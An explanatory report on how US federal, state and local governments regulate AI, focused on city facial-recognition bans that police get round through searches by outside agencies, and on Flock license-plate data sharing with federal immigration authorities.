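# Local and state limits on AI in the United States: how higher levels of government get around them, and when a large state's rules spread

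## Who can make rules about AI in the United States

In the United States, the federal government, states, cities, and counties can all make rules about artificial intelligence (AI). San Francisco forbids its police to use facial recognition. Illinois regulates how employers use AI. The president has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that displaces those state laws, so a company or a police department may have to follow rules from several governments at once.

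States have been the most active of the three levels of government. In *Technology Federalism*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2025) called them "regulators of first resort" on new technologies where Congress has been slow to legislate. But each rule binds only certain people. Another government can often do what the rule forbids, and can sometimes cancel the rule, depending on the powers that American law gives each level.

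### The federal government

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states. Congress may pass a law only if it is based on one of those powers. The Tenth Amendment confirms that all other powers stay with the states or the people.

Courts have changed their view of how much the list of federal powers covers. Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of the official commentary on the Constitution, describes two cases that show the change. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labor across state lines, because it saw factory work as a local matter for the states. In 1941 it overruled that decision and upheld a federal law on wages and hours. Since then it has generally accepted federal regulation of the economy. It would very probably also uphold a federal law on AI products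 that companies sell nationwide, so the lack of a broad federal AI statute is mostly due to politics.

Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, laws that Congress makes within its powers prevail over state law. The clause makes the Constitution, federal laws made in accordance with it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." Judges in every state must follow them, even when they conflict with the state's own constitution or statutes.

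The Supremacy Clause addressed a problem under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the country from 1781 to 1789. Constitution Annotated's *Article VI* (2022) explains that it was unclear whether federal law bound a state's courts before the state passed its own law to carry it out. The 1783 peace treaty with Britain, for example, protected the collection of prewar debts, but British creditors could not be sure that state courts would honor it. James Madison complained that federal law was merely "recommendatory" for the states.

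Three doctrines now settle most conflicts between the layers:

- Preemption is the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's law.
- Intergovernmental immunity is the rule that states and cities may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it, as the Supreme Court restated in *United States v. Washington* (2022).
- Anticommandeering is the rule that the federal government may not order states or cities to carry out federal programs.

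Preemption and immunity protect federal power, while anticommandeering protects states and cities. A city can therefore refuse to let its employees help with a federal surveillance program, but it cannot forbid federal agents to run that program on its streets.

Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or a court can infer preemption from a federal law's structure and purpose. A presidential order has less legal force than a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. None of these is a statute. Alan Butler,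 who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

The Supremacy Clause gives Butler's argument some support because it refers to "Laws" and does not mention presidential orders. But federal agency regulations can also preempt state law, so much depends on the authority Congress has already given the agency.

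The federal government can also influence state laws by offering or withholding money. The same executive order, signed in December 2025, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding in a federal broadband program. These states can keep their laws, but their legislators may decide that the laws are not worth the lost funding.

### The states

A state legislature can pass a law on any subject unless the federal Constitution, a valid federal law, or the state's own constitution forbids it. Lawyers call this general authority the police power. States use it to run schools, zone land, and punish street crime, and it is the main reason states could begin regulating AI without waiting for Congress.

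States are widely using their power to make rules about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots alone this year. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states examining children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI, and developers' duties to guard against catastrophe. Both parties are interested, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, an announcement from a technology industry association. Most bills never become law, so bill counts measure interest better than they measure the number of rules in force.

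A state can also scale back its AI law without losing in court. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC objected that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's account does not establish that the lawsuits caused the change.

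### Cities and counties

The federal Constitution does not mention local governments. Legally, cities and counties are creations of their states and have the powers their state gives them. The details vary so much that the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power* counts more than fifty different legal situations.

The narrow approach is Dillon's Rule, named after an Iowa judge, John F. Dillon, who set it out in 1868. Under this rule a city has only:

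- the powers that the state has expressly granted
- the powers that those grants necessarily or fairly imply
- the powers that are essential to the city's declared purposes, as opposed to merely convenient.

Under Dillon's rule, if there is reasonable doubt about whether a city has a power, courts decide that it does not. Thomas Cooley, a judge on Michigan's highest court, disagreed and wrote in 1871 that municipalities have some inherent right to govern themselves. Courts in a few states followed Cooley for a while, but the US Supreme Court sided with Dillon in 1907.

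Under Dillon's Rule, a city could do little without the state legislature's permission, and in the late 1800s legislatures met only for short sessions every two years. In the early 1900s many states therefore began to adopt home rule, which lets cities govern local matters without asking the state for each power separately. In Pennsylvania, which has both systems, a town without home rule can act only where state law authorizes it, while a town with home rule can act unless state law stops it.

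Neither Dillon's Rule nor home rule works quite as its definition suggests. Tennessee courts still apply Dillon's Rule, but MTAS's *Dillon's Rule*, from a University of Tennessee service that advises cities, describes a 2001 case in which the state's highest court let a county school board arbitrate a contract. No statute expressly allowed this, but the court found the power implied. Home rule covers only certain fields, judges keep reinterpreting it, and in most states the legislature can still override a city.

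For AI, the distinction matters most when a city wants to regulate someone other than itself. Suppose a city council wants to stop grocery stores from scanning shoppers' faces. A council with broad home rule can assume it may act unless a state law prevents it. A council under Dillon's Rule has to find a state grant of power that lets it regulate stores this way, and any serious doubt counts against it. The council could much more easily tell its own police department which software to use, since running the department is already its job.

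### What a local restriction can cover

A local restriction is a city or county rule that limits the use of an AI system. There are three kinds, which govern the local government's own staff, private companies, or what the government buys.

The most familiar local rules on AI apply to a city's own departments. EPIC's *State Facial Recognition Policy* records that San Francisco, Oakland, and Somerville, Massachusetts, all banned facial recognition by city agencies, including the police, between May and July 2019. Oakland also protected whistleblowers and prohibited non-disclosure agreements, which makes it harder for a department to use the technology in secret.

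Rules for private companies are more ambitious. The National League of Cities' *Facial Recognition Guide for Cities* (2021) notes that grocery stores use facial recognition to track customers' shopping habits, and that cities are debating private use alongside government use. Portland, Oregon's 2020 ban covered both businesses and the local police, according to press coverage cited by The Crime Report, a criminal justice news outlet. A city needs regulatory authority to impose such a rule, and the rule gives companies a reason to sue or to lobby the state for a law that overrides it.

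Purchasing rules apply before a city acquires a tool. In San Francisco, departments that want surveillance technology must prepare an impact report and a use policy and get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The list of local ordinances in *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, also shows that San Francisco lets people sue over violations. Three localities go further and let courts exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of the rules.

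A purchasing rule may be less of a target for preemption because it leaves the vendor free to sell the same product to everyone else. The leading preemption bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would block some state rules for AI developers but leave state procurement rules in force. However, a rule that applies only to purchases can miss tools the city doesn't pay for, such as free trials.

### Three questions to ask about any restriction

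A law's name is a poor guide to its effect. A "ban on facial recognition" may leave most of the facial recognition in a city unaffected. To work out what a restriction does, it helps to ask whom it binds, who else can lawfully do what it restricts, and who can override it.

#### Example: a city bans police facial recognition

A city council votes to prohibit its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, as San Francisco did in 2019.

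The ban applies to people who work for the city, but not to state troopers, federal agents or local shops. In most places it also does not apply to the county sheriff, who answers to a different government.

Anyone a city's facial recognition ban doesn't cover can still use the technology unless another law stops them. A city ban has no power over a federal agency such as US Customs and Border Protection, which has tested facial recognition where travelers enter and leave the country. It is harder to tell whether a ban applies when an outside agency runs a search and passes the result to the city's police. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) describes such a dispute in Northampton, Massachusetts. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, disagreed with the police chief's reading of the city's ban, pointing out that the ordinance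 forbids police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exceptions. The answer in each city therefore depends on whether its ban covers only operating the software or also requesting and using results.

A city council can overturn its own ban on facial recognition, as New Orleans did in July 2022, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The state can usually override a city's ban too, since the city's powers come from the state. A state's position can also change quickly. Virginia banned local police from identifying people with biometrics, then replaced the ban a year later with looser guidelines that allow broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. Congress could also pass a law preempting local bans, but it has not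 done so. Some limits expire on their own. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect in January 2020 and had a term of three years.

Roughly 18 cities had banned police facial recognition by the end of 2020. Five more municipalities followed in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023. *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*, published by Biometric Update, reports that a trade group for security companies counted 21 cities or counties with bans by May 2024, plus the state of Vermont. The two counts may use different definitions, so the drop from about 23 to 21 is only a rough sign of how many bans ended.

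### AI rules in December 2026

State AI laws are taking effect at different times. In July 2026 AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, listed Illinois's law on AI in employment as already in effect. It gave January 1, 2027 as the start date for Colorado's AI Act and for New York's law on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more computation than a threshold set in the law. California and Illinois also have frontier AI laws.

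| Government | AI rules in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and counties | Bans on police facial recognition in about 21 places (2024 count), approval rules for surveillance technology, and a few limits on businesses, as in Portland | Biometric Update; NACDL; The Crime Report |
| States | Laws on frontier developers (California, New York, Illinois), on AI in employment (Illinois) and on notices about AI (Colorado), some starting in 2027 | AI Law Tracker; Broadband Breakfast |
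| Federal government | No statute that displaces state AI law; an executive order against state laws, a White House framework, a proposed FTC statement and a pending bill | Broadband Breakfast |

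## City bans on facial recognition and searches run by other agencies

An officer whose city bans facial recognition can still get a search done by an agency outside the ban, in four steps:

1. The officer has a photo of an unidentified suspect, often a still from a security camera.
2. The officer sends the photo to an agency that the ban does not cover, such as a suburban police department.
3. That agency runs the photo through its own software, which compares the face with a database of images and lists possible matches.
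4. The agency sends back a name or a set of photos, and the officer uses it as a lead.

The city cannot stop the outside agency from searching, but it can forbid its own officer to send the photo or use the result.

### What San Francisco's ordinance covers

San Francisco's ban is one subsection of a longer ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which took effect on July 15, 2019. The ban applies to every city official, department, board and commission, but the district attorney and the sheriff are exempt for investigations and prosecutions if they certify in writing that they need a specific technology. The ban also does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port.

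No one else in city government may "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. The second part of that rule makes the ordinance relevant to outside searches, since a name sent back by another agency is information obtained from the technology. An officer who receives a match without asking for it does not break the law, as long as the department logs it in its annual surveillance report. City departments may generally use information that outsiders gather through other kinds of surveillance.

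In December 2019 San Francisco amended its ban so that departments could keep devices with built-in facial recognition. The amendment, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), limited both halves of the ban to technology on "City-issued" software, products or devices. A lawyer for the city could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover results from another agency's software. The police have read the ban more broadly. In a letter to the supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) quoted its January 2021 bulletin, which told all officers that they could not use facial recognition results "from city or non-city entities", with very narrow exceptions.

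Before residents can sue over a violation, they must give the city written notice and 30 days to correct it. If the city does not correct it, any person affected can sue for a court order, and winners can recover their attorney's fees. The enforcement section does not provide for damages.

### The 2020 gun case

The first public dispute over an outside search in San Francisco began when police sent neighboring agencies a routine bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun illegally. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a fusion center where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, ran the photo through facial recognition software and sent back a name.

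The San Francisco Chronicle reported the match in September 2020, after the man had been charged. Police said they had not asked for a search, and that several officers had recognized the man before the match arrived. City officials said the ban still prevented the department from using NCRIC's identification. A police spokesman then told The Markup that the department could not use such identifications in the future.

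The legal question is whether a bulletin counts as a request for a facial recognition search. NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the center runs such a search whenever it gets an identification request. An officer who knows this can send a bulletin that doesn't mention facial recognition and still expect a search. Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's district attorney, said he saw evidence that police commonly relied on this. A police spokesman called Boudin's claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory" (MacMillan, Washington Post, 2024).

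It would be hard to close this route by banning bulletins, because they also have ordinary uses. In a 2021 stabbing case, San Francisco police sent three bulletins to their own officers and other agencies, and a San Francisco officer recognized the suspect.

### Requests in San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco police have admitted directly asking other agencies for searches. Their 2023 letter lists four requests by two unnamed officers. MacMillan counted five searches because one request covered two incidents. "Officer A" asked a fusion center for help with robbery and assault cases in May 2020. "Officer B" asked a fusion center, and then the police in neighboring Daly City, about the stabbing in June 2021. None of the searches produced a match.

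Poor training explains only some of these requests. The department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, 14 months after the law took effect, so Officer A had not yet been trained on it. But Officer B made both requests almost five months after the bulletin told all officers that such searches were unlawful.

In April 2023 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed a resolution accepting the police report and noting that the department was improving its training (*Annual Surveillance Report Regarding Surveillance Technology*, 2023). A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance but that the department had faced no consequences from the city. He would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

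Outside searches were more productive in Austin, Texas. The city council's 2020 resolution prohibits city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger. MacMillan found that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away.

In at least six cases between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police to ask for a facial recognition search. In at least seven others, Leander police sent results although it was not clear that anyone had asked. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name had circulated among Austin police. One Austin detective wrote to him on the robbery unit's recommendation. Some of the searches appeared to produce matches, and at least two men identified this way were later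 awaiting trial.

Leander used Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Clearview bars customers from sharing their accounts with other agencies, and its chief executive said in 2023 that it would restrict the export of results. Neither measure stopped an officer from pasting images into an email.

Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorized these searches, and that it would investigate. Austin's rule already covered information from outside, so the failure was in enforcement.

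### The lawsuit and the weakening of the ordinance

Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, tested San Francisco's enforcement process in June 2023, when it sent the city a notice alleging that police had not submitted required reports and policies for technologies they already used. The group's director, Brian Hofer, had helped draft the ordinance. The San Francisco Police Department replied in *San Francisco Administrative Code 19B.8 (a)- Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023) that a city technology committee had set the schedule and that a hiring freeze had slowed the work. The department promised to submit a new policy every month starting that August.

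Secure Justice sued the San Francisco police in July 2024, alleging that they had failed to submit 42 use policies, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The complaint, quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), also claimed that police were violating the facial recognition ban by outsourcing searches to Daly City and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC). KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* reports that the group wants a court order against the practice and an audit covering five years.

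The Voice of San Francisco reported that the case was still open in October 2025. In summer 2026, Hofer said in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* that the group was "presently litigating" against the city for violating the ban. Neither outlet reported a ruling on outsourced searches.

In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the rules around the city's facial recognition ban by approving Proposition E. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, police can now start using a new surveillance technology and submit a policy for approval within a year. They can then keep using it unless the supervisors vote to disapprove the policy. Proposition E also exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance ordinance.

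The ban on facial recognition is still in the code. One could argue that it doesn't cover the exempted cameras, because it is in the chapter that no longer applies to them. But its opening clause makes it override the rest of the chapter, which suggests that facial recognition on those cameras is still banned.

In September 2025, San Francisco Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding attorney's fees to people who sue under the ordinance and win. Dorsey said the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits." The city had won one earlier case, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed in 2020 over police use of a business district's cameras. They lost in the trial court and on appeal. EFF replied to Dorsey that residents usually need a lawyer to enforce the law and that officials are often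 reluctant to report their peers. The bill was still pending in July 2026, according to San Francisco Public Press.

That same month the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to pass a 362-page clean-up of the city's codes. Mission Local (2026) reported that the clean-up reduced the frequency of surveillance technology audits from once a year to once every five years. The previous year's audit had criticized law enforcement's ability to claim exemptions and noted that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring surveillance technology.

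### How the wording differs between cities

Some cities allowed outside searches from the start. In January 2021 The Markup reviewed 17 bans and found that officials in six of the cities (Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison, Northampton and Easthampton) said police could still get facial recognition results from others. The review is almost six years old, so it is better evidence of how cities drafted their bans than of what their police do today.

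Pittsburgh's ban exempts databases, programs and technology that another government entity operates, so the city can still use facial recognition through other agencies. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, said the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and called the bill "window dressing." Pittsburgh police told MacMillan in 2024 that they do not use the technology.

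**Minneapolis** passed an ordinance in 2021 that bars its police from accessing facial recognition through partner agencies and from asking those agencies to use it for them, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. County records showed that Minneapolis police had used the Hennepin County sheriff's system 237 times in five years. Police chief Medaria Arradondo objected that nobody had consulted him, although the ACLU of Minnesota said it had raised the matter in quarterly meetings.

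**Berkeley**, California, also forbids officials to "request" facial recognition. But its municipal code lets police receive evidence about a specific crime, even if facial recognition may have produced it, as long as they did not intentionally solicit the evidence.

**Portland**, Oregon, bans businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as restaurants and shops. This stops a store from using it to identify customers and pass their names to the police, which most city bans don't address. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, and a local business group asked for exemptions for banks, hotels, retailers and others. The rules allow facial recognition where a business or agency needs it to comply with other laws, as border officers do at the airport.

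| How a match reaches the police | Clause that closes the route | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer asks another agency to search | Ban on requesting a search or soliciting the result | Minneapolis, Berkeley, San Francisco | Biometric Update; Berkeley Municipal Code; San Francisco Administrative Code |
| An officer uses a partner agency's system | Ban on access through partners | Minneapolis | Biometric Update |
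| Another agency sends a match unasked | Ban on using any information obtained from the technology, with no exception for unsolicited results | Austin, outside approved emergencies | MacMillan |
| A shop identifies a customer and tells the police | Ban on use in places open to the public | Portland | The Markup |

### New York's fire department search

In 2025, news outlets including THE CITY reported that New York police had got around a facial recognition "ban" with help from the fire department (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The court record confirms most of the story about the search, which took place in June 2024, but the "ban" was the police department's own policy.

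Judge Valentina Morales laid out the facts in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A* (2025). Police were looking for a young man accused of throwing an object at someone during a protest at Columbia University. Their own software had found no match, so they posted his picture online. A fire marshal ran the picture through the fire department's Clearview account, found photos from a high school graduation and emailed them to a detective, who had a name about two hours later.

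The marshal also obtained the man's driver's license photo, which police could not get without a court order or subpoena. Police lengthened or shortened the neck in the image, for reasons not established in the record, and put it in a photo lineup, from which the alleged victim picked him out.

Police policy allowed comparisons only with arrest and parole photos unless a senior official approved a wider search. Morales found that the steps in the emails "clearly contravene" that policy. Prosecutors gave conflicting accounts of how the marshal became involved, and Morales thought the emails might suggest that the police had asked for help. The judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had missed the speedy trial deadline, after failing to properly disclose the fire department's records and other evidence. The dismissal did not depend on whether the search was lawful.

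The police department wrote this rule and can change it, and the rule did not bind the fire department. An ordinance like San Francisco's, which covers every city department, would have applied to both the marshal and the detective.

The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented the defendant, asked the city's Department of Investigation to look into this and other searches. In one, the department's authorized facial recognition unit reported no possible matches. A few hours later, a detective uploaded one, which internal records showed had come from a different unit.

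### Why outside searches are hard to detect

Police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. They treat a match as a lead and do not present it in court, so prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it, according to lawyers and judges MacMillan interviewed. In Miami, arrest reports for protesters police had found through facial recognition referred only to "investigative means."

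When another agency runs the search, defendants face a further obstacle because the records belong to that agency. In New Jersey, an appeals court ruled that a defendant named Arteaga was entitled to details of the technology that had identified him. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they could not provide those details, largely because an agency in another state had made the match. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

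City records are not always easier to get. San Francisco's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that police had not responded adequately to EFF's requests about facial recognition and the department's relationship with NCRIC.

The searches that came to light left written records. Reporters found Austin's in emails, and New York's emerged because a defense lawyer asked about the fire department. Minneapolis's 237 searches could be counted because the county kept a log. A phone call between two officers may leave no record. Annual reports and audits can help, but a department that wants to hide a search can leave it out of its report, and San Francisco will now wait five years between audits.

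### The police case for outside searches

Police argue that they should not ignore information about a serious crime just because of how another agency found it. Sena told MacMillan that NCRIC did not want to make anyone violate their policies, but that if it had a lead on a murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it." San Francisco's ban does not apply to NCRIC, so its analysts can search without breaking city rules. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, made a similar argument for keeping the technology after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, when police used it to identify rioters.

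Police also stress that a match is only a starting point. The NYPD (2026) says in its current facial recognition policy that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. The department credits the technology with helping to solve robberies and shootings since 2011 and with identifying people with memory loss.

The New York case shows the limits of that safeguard. Morales found no evidence connecting the defendant to the incident apart from the alleged victim's identification, which police obtained by showing him a photo they found through the search. The other evidence in a case may therefore depend on the match. MacMillan counted at least seven lawsuits by innocent people who said that facial recognition had contributed to their wrongful arrest, and six of the seven were Black. Clearview's chief executive also warned customers that sharing results with untrained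 people could lead to more mistakes. This happens in outside searches when the requesting officers have no facial recognition training because their city bans the technology.

Critics also object that officers are overriding a decision that belongs to elected officials. Mohammad Tajsar, an ACLU lawyer in Southern California, told The Markup that police will use any exception a city gives them. But stricter wording may be hard to follow. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said police may struggle to trace where a tip came from, and worried that they would ignore a ban that covered all outside information. Crockford thought a federal restriction would work best. A state law can also cover a city and its suburbs together, as Vermont's ban does, so police could not ask a neighboring department to run a search.

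## Shared license plate databases and federal searches

An officer in a city that bans facial recognition usually needs another agency's help to use it. But once a police department turns on sharing for its license plate database, officers elsewhere can search the data themselves, without the department approving each search.

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, is the largest provider of license plate reader systems in the United States. According to mid-2026 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) figures cited by Common Dreams, more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock's 80,000 to 100,000 devices, which make more than 20 billion scans a month.

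### How the network works

A Flock camera photographs every car that passes. AI software turns each picture into text, including the plate number, the make and color, and details such as a roof rack or a broken window. Flock stores the text in a central database. An officer can search by plate number or description and get a list of the times and places where cameras recorded matching cars.

Each Flock Safety customer decides how widely to share its camera data. According to the company's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), police can keep the data to themselves or share it with individual agencies, agencies within a chosen radius, the whole state or the whole country. They can turn on the nationwide option, called national lookup, by checking one box. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had opted in, according to The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of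 the Deportation Wars*.

Officers must give a reason for every search. Flock lists the searches in monthly audit reports for the department that owns the data, with the searcher's agency and stated reason. The reports don't include what the searches found.

Even when no one runs a search, the system compares each passing plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, many of them from an FBI database, and alerts local police when it finds a match.

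### How federal agencies got local data

A department can share its license plate data directly with a federal agency by adding the agency to its list of sharing partners. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights requested sharing settings and audit reports from 48 law enforcement agencies in Washington state and reviewed records from 35. Its *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.

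In August 2025, the Denver television station 9NEWS obtained records from the police in Loveland, Colorado, and uncovered how the Border Patrol, which was not a Flock customer, got this access. It published the story as *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*. Flock first described a one-to-one arrangement with Loveland and said the Border Patrol had no direct access to its network, then acknowledged a pilot program. Boulder Reporting Lab explains that Flock had given the Border Patrol its own account, which agents could use to ask police departments for access.

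The pilot was much larger than Flock first suggested. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. Flock paused its pilots with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate.

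The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) found Border Patrol searches in the audit reports of ten more Washington police departments that had not explicitly agreed to share data with the agency. Renton's list of sharing partners included no federal or out-of-state agencies, yet its audit recorded Border Patrol searches in June 2025.

UWCHR could not establish why the Border Patrol had access to the departments' data. The departments may have ticked the national lookup box without realizing that it gave the Border Patrol access, or Flock may have given the Border Patrol wider access than any department chose. Police in Lynnwood, Washington, launched their cameras in June 2025 and soon learned that a "vendor-enabled" nationwide search feature gave outsiders more access than the police had authorized, according to Techdirt. They worked with Flock to turn it off.

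A local officer with a Flock account can look up a car for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and pass on the result. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed the practice in May 2025. Some officers described the searches as informal favors. That same month, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office in Washington made two searches that covered 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason.

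Federal agents have also used local police accounts. Loveland police let an agent from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives use theirs, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that a federal agent made 26 ICE-related searches of Denver's data this way in April 2025. Denver had left the national directory on April 8 but still shared data with other Colorado departments, including Loveland. 9NEWS's *Denver cuts off Loveland’s access to Flock license plate-reading camera data* reports that Denver later stopped sharing with Loveland.

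The FBI database has a hotlist called "Immigration Violator" that contains only entries made by ICE. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that it includes plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. Local police choose their hotlists in Flock's settings, and if they select this one, they get an alert when a listed car drives past a camera. Flock says ICE gets no alert, but the police can call ICE or stop the car.

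Police in Sparks, Nevada, had this hotlist turned on even though their public Flock page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. EFF had heard back from only 13 of the agencies it asked, so it is unclear how common this is.

### How many searches there were

| Data searched | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock networks nationwide, from the logs of police in Danville, Illinois | More than 4,000 lookups for immigration-related reasons | June 2024 to May 2025 | 404 Media; Reason |
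| Denver | Nearly 1,400 searches related to ICE or immigration | 2024 and 2025 | The Colorado Sun |
| San Francisco | 1.6 million searches by out-of-state agencies | 2024 to 2025 | Mission Local |
| San Francisco | At least 19 searches marked as related to ICE | August 2024 to February 2025 | EFF |

The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, first reported the story behind both San Francisco figures. Many of the 1.6 million searches were probably for cars with no connection to San Francisco, because a national lookup covers thousands of networks at once and each network's audit report lists it separately.

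The figure of 19 is a minimum because it includes only searches where the officer mentioned ICE. The Danville figure also depends on what officers typed, and on police departments' statements to 404 Media, and it includes some searches with only a "potential immigration focus". According to Reason, the logs ran from June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025. Every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after President Trump took office in January 2025, although officers had mentioned ICE under President Biden too.

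None of these figures shows how many people ICE found.

### What California and Illinois forbid

Under California's SB 34, a public agency may not "sell, share, or transfer" license plate reader data except to another public agency. The law defines a public agency as the state, a city, a county or another part of the state's government, which leaves out the FBI and the Texas police. EFF's *Immediate Disclosure Request* (2025), a letter to the San Francisco police written with the ACLU of Northern California, notes that the state attorney general reads the law the same way. The purpose of the search doesn't matter, so a San Francisco officer who opens the database to Texas police looking for a murderer still breaks SB 34.

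A second California law, SB 54, forbids state and local police from using their resources for immigration enforcement. The ban applies to an officer in Los Angeles who runs a search for ICE.

Illinois allows more sharing but restricts how the data can be used. Under a 2023 law, out-of-state police who want Illinois data must first promise in writing not to use it to enforce other states' laws on abortion or immigration.

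California's rule is easier to apply than Illinois's. A California department can tell who is asking and can turn off sharing with everyone outside the state, while an Illinois department has to trust what the searcher tells it.

California and Illinois both put the main duty on the agency that holds the data because they control that agency. California can order the San Francisco police to change a setting, but it has no such authority over a sheriff's deputy in Georgia, who may not be breaking any Georgia law by searching San Francisco's camera data. If a Georgia deputy breaks a promise made to an Illinois department, the department's most practical remedy is to stop sharing data with the deputy's agency.

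In May 2025, someone at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's license plate database for a woman who had ended a pregnancy. The search covered cameras in Prosser and Yakima, Washington, a state that protects access to abortion. Washington had no law on plate readers at the time, but even a strict one would have applied to the police in Prosser and Yakima, not to the Texas sheriff's office.

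Some departments have responded by sharing only within their own state. Boulder, Colorado, turned off national lookup in June 2025 so that its partners would be "governed by the same laws we are", according to the City of Boulder's *Flock Safety*. Boulder Reporting Lab (2025) found that the Border Patrol had already included the city in more than 100 searches.

Limiting the sharing of plate data to one state helps only if police there follow its law. The Markup (2025) identified ten California agencies that had searched plate data for ICE. LAist's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* reports more than 100 violations by Southern California agencies in one month.

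### Flock's software changes

Flock says its customers own their data and decide who sees it, and that there is "no hidden back-door access". After the pilot program became public, the company began labeling federal agencies as federal and excluding them from statewide and national searches. It also now blocks searches whose stated reason is immigration or reproductive care in states that prohibit them, and requires officers to choose an offense type from a menu.

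These changes seem to have closed the route that CBP used, but not the one through local officers. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes an audit report from Ball State University in Indiana. In January 2026, police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission made 38 searches for immigration reasons, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Flock said that it blocks such searches where state law forbids cooperation with immigration enforcement, and that elsewhere its customers decide.

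The wildlife officers had federal immigration powers under an agreement with ICE. By August 2026, ICE had cooperative agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Blocking federal accounts does little to limit ICE's access because so many local officers can search on its behalf.

The filters also depend on officers giving the real reason for a search. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, worried that an officer could pick a more "palatable" offense from the menu. Jay Stanley of the ACLU made the same point about the audit reports, where many entries say only "investigation". Flock also doesn't log blocked searches on the cameras they would have reached, so a city may not learn that anyone tried to search its cameras.

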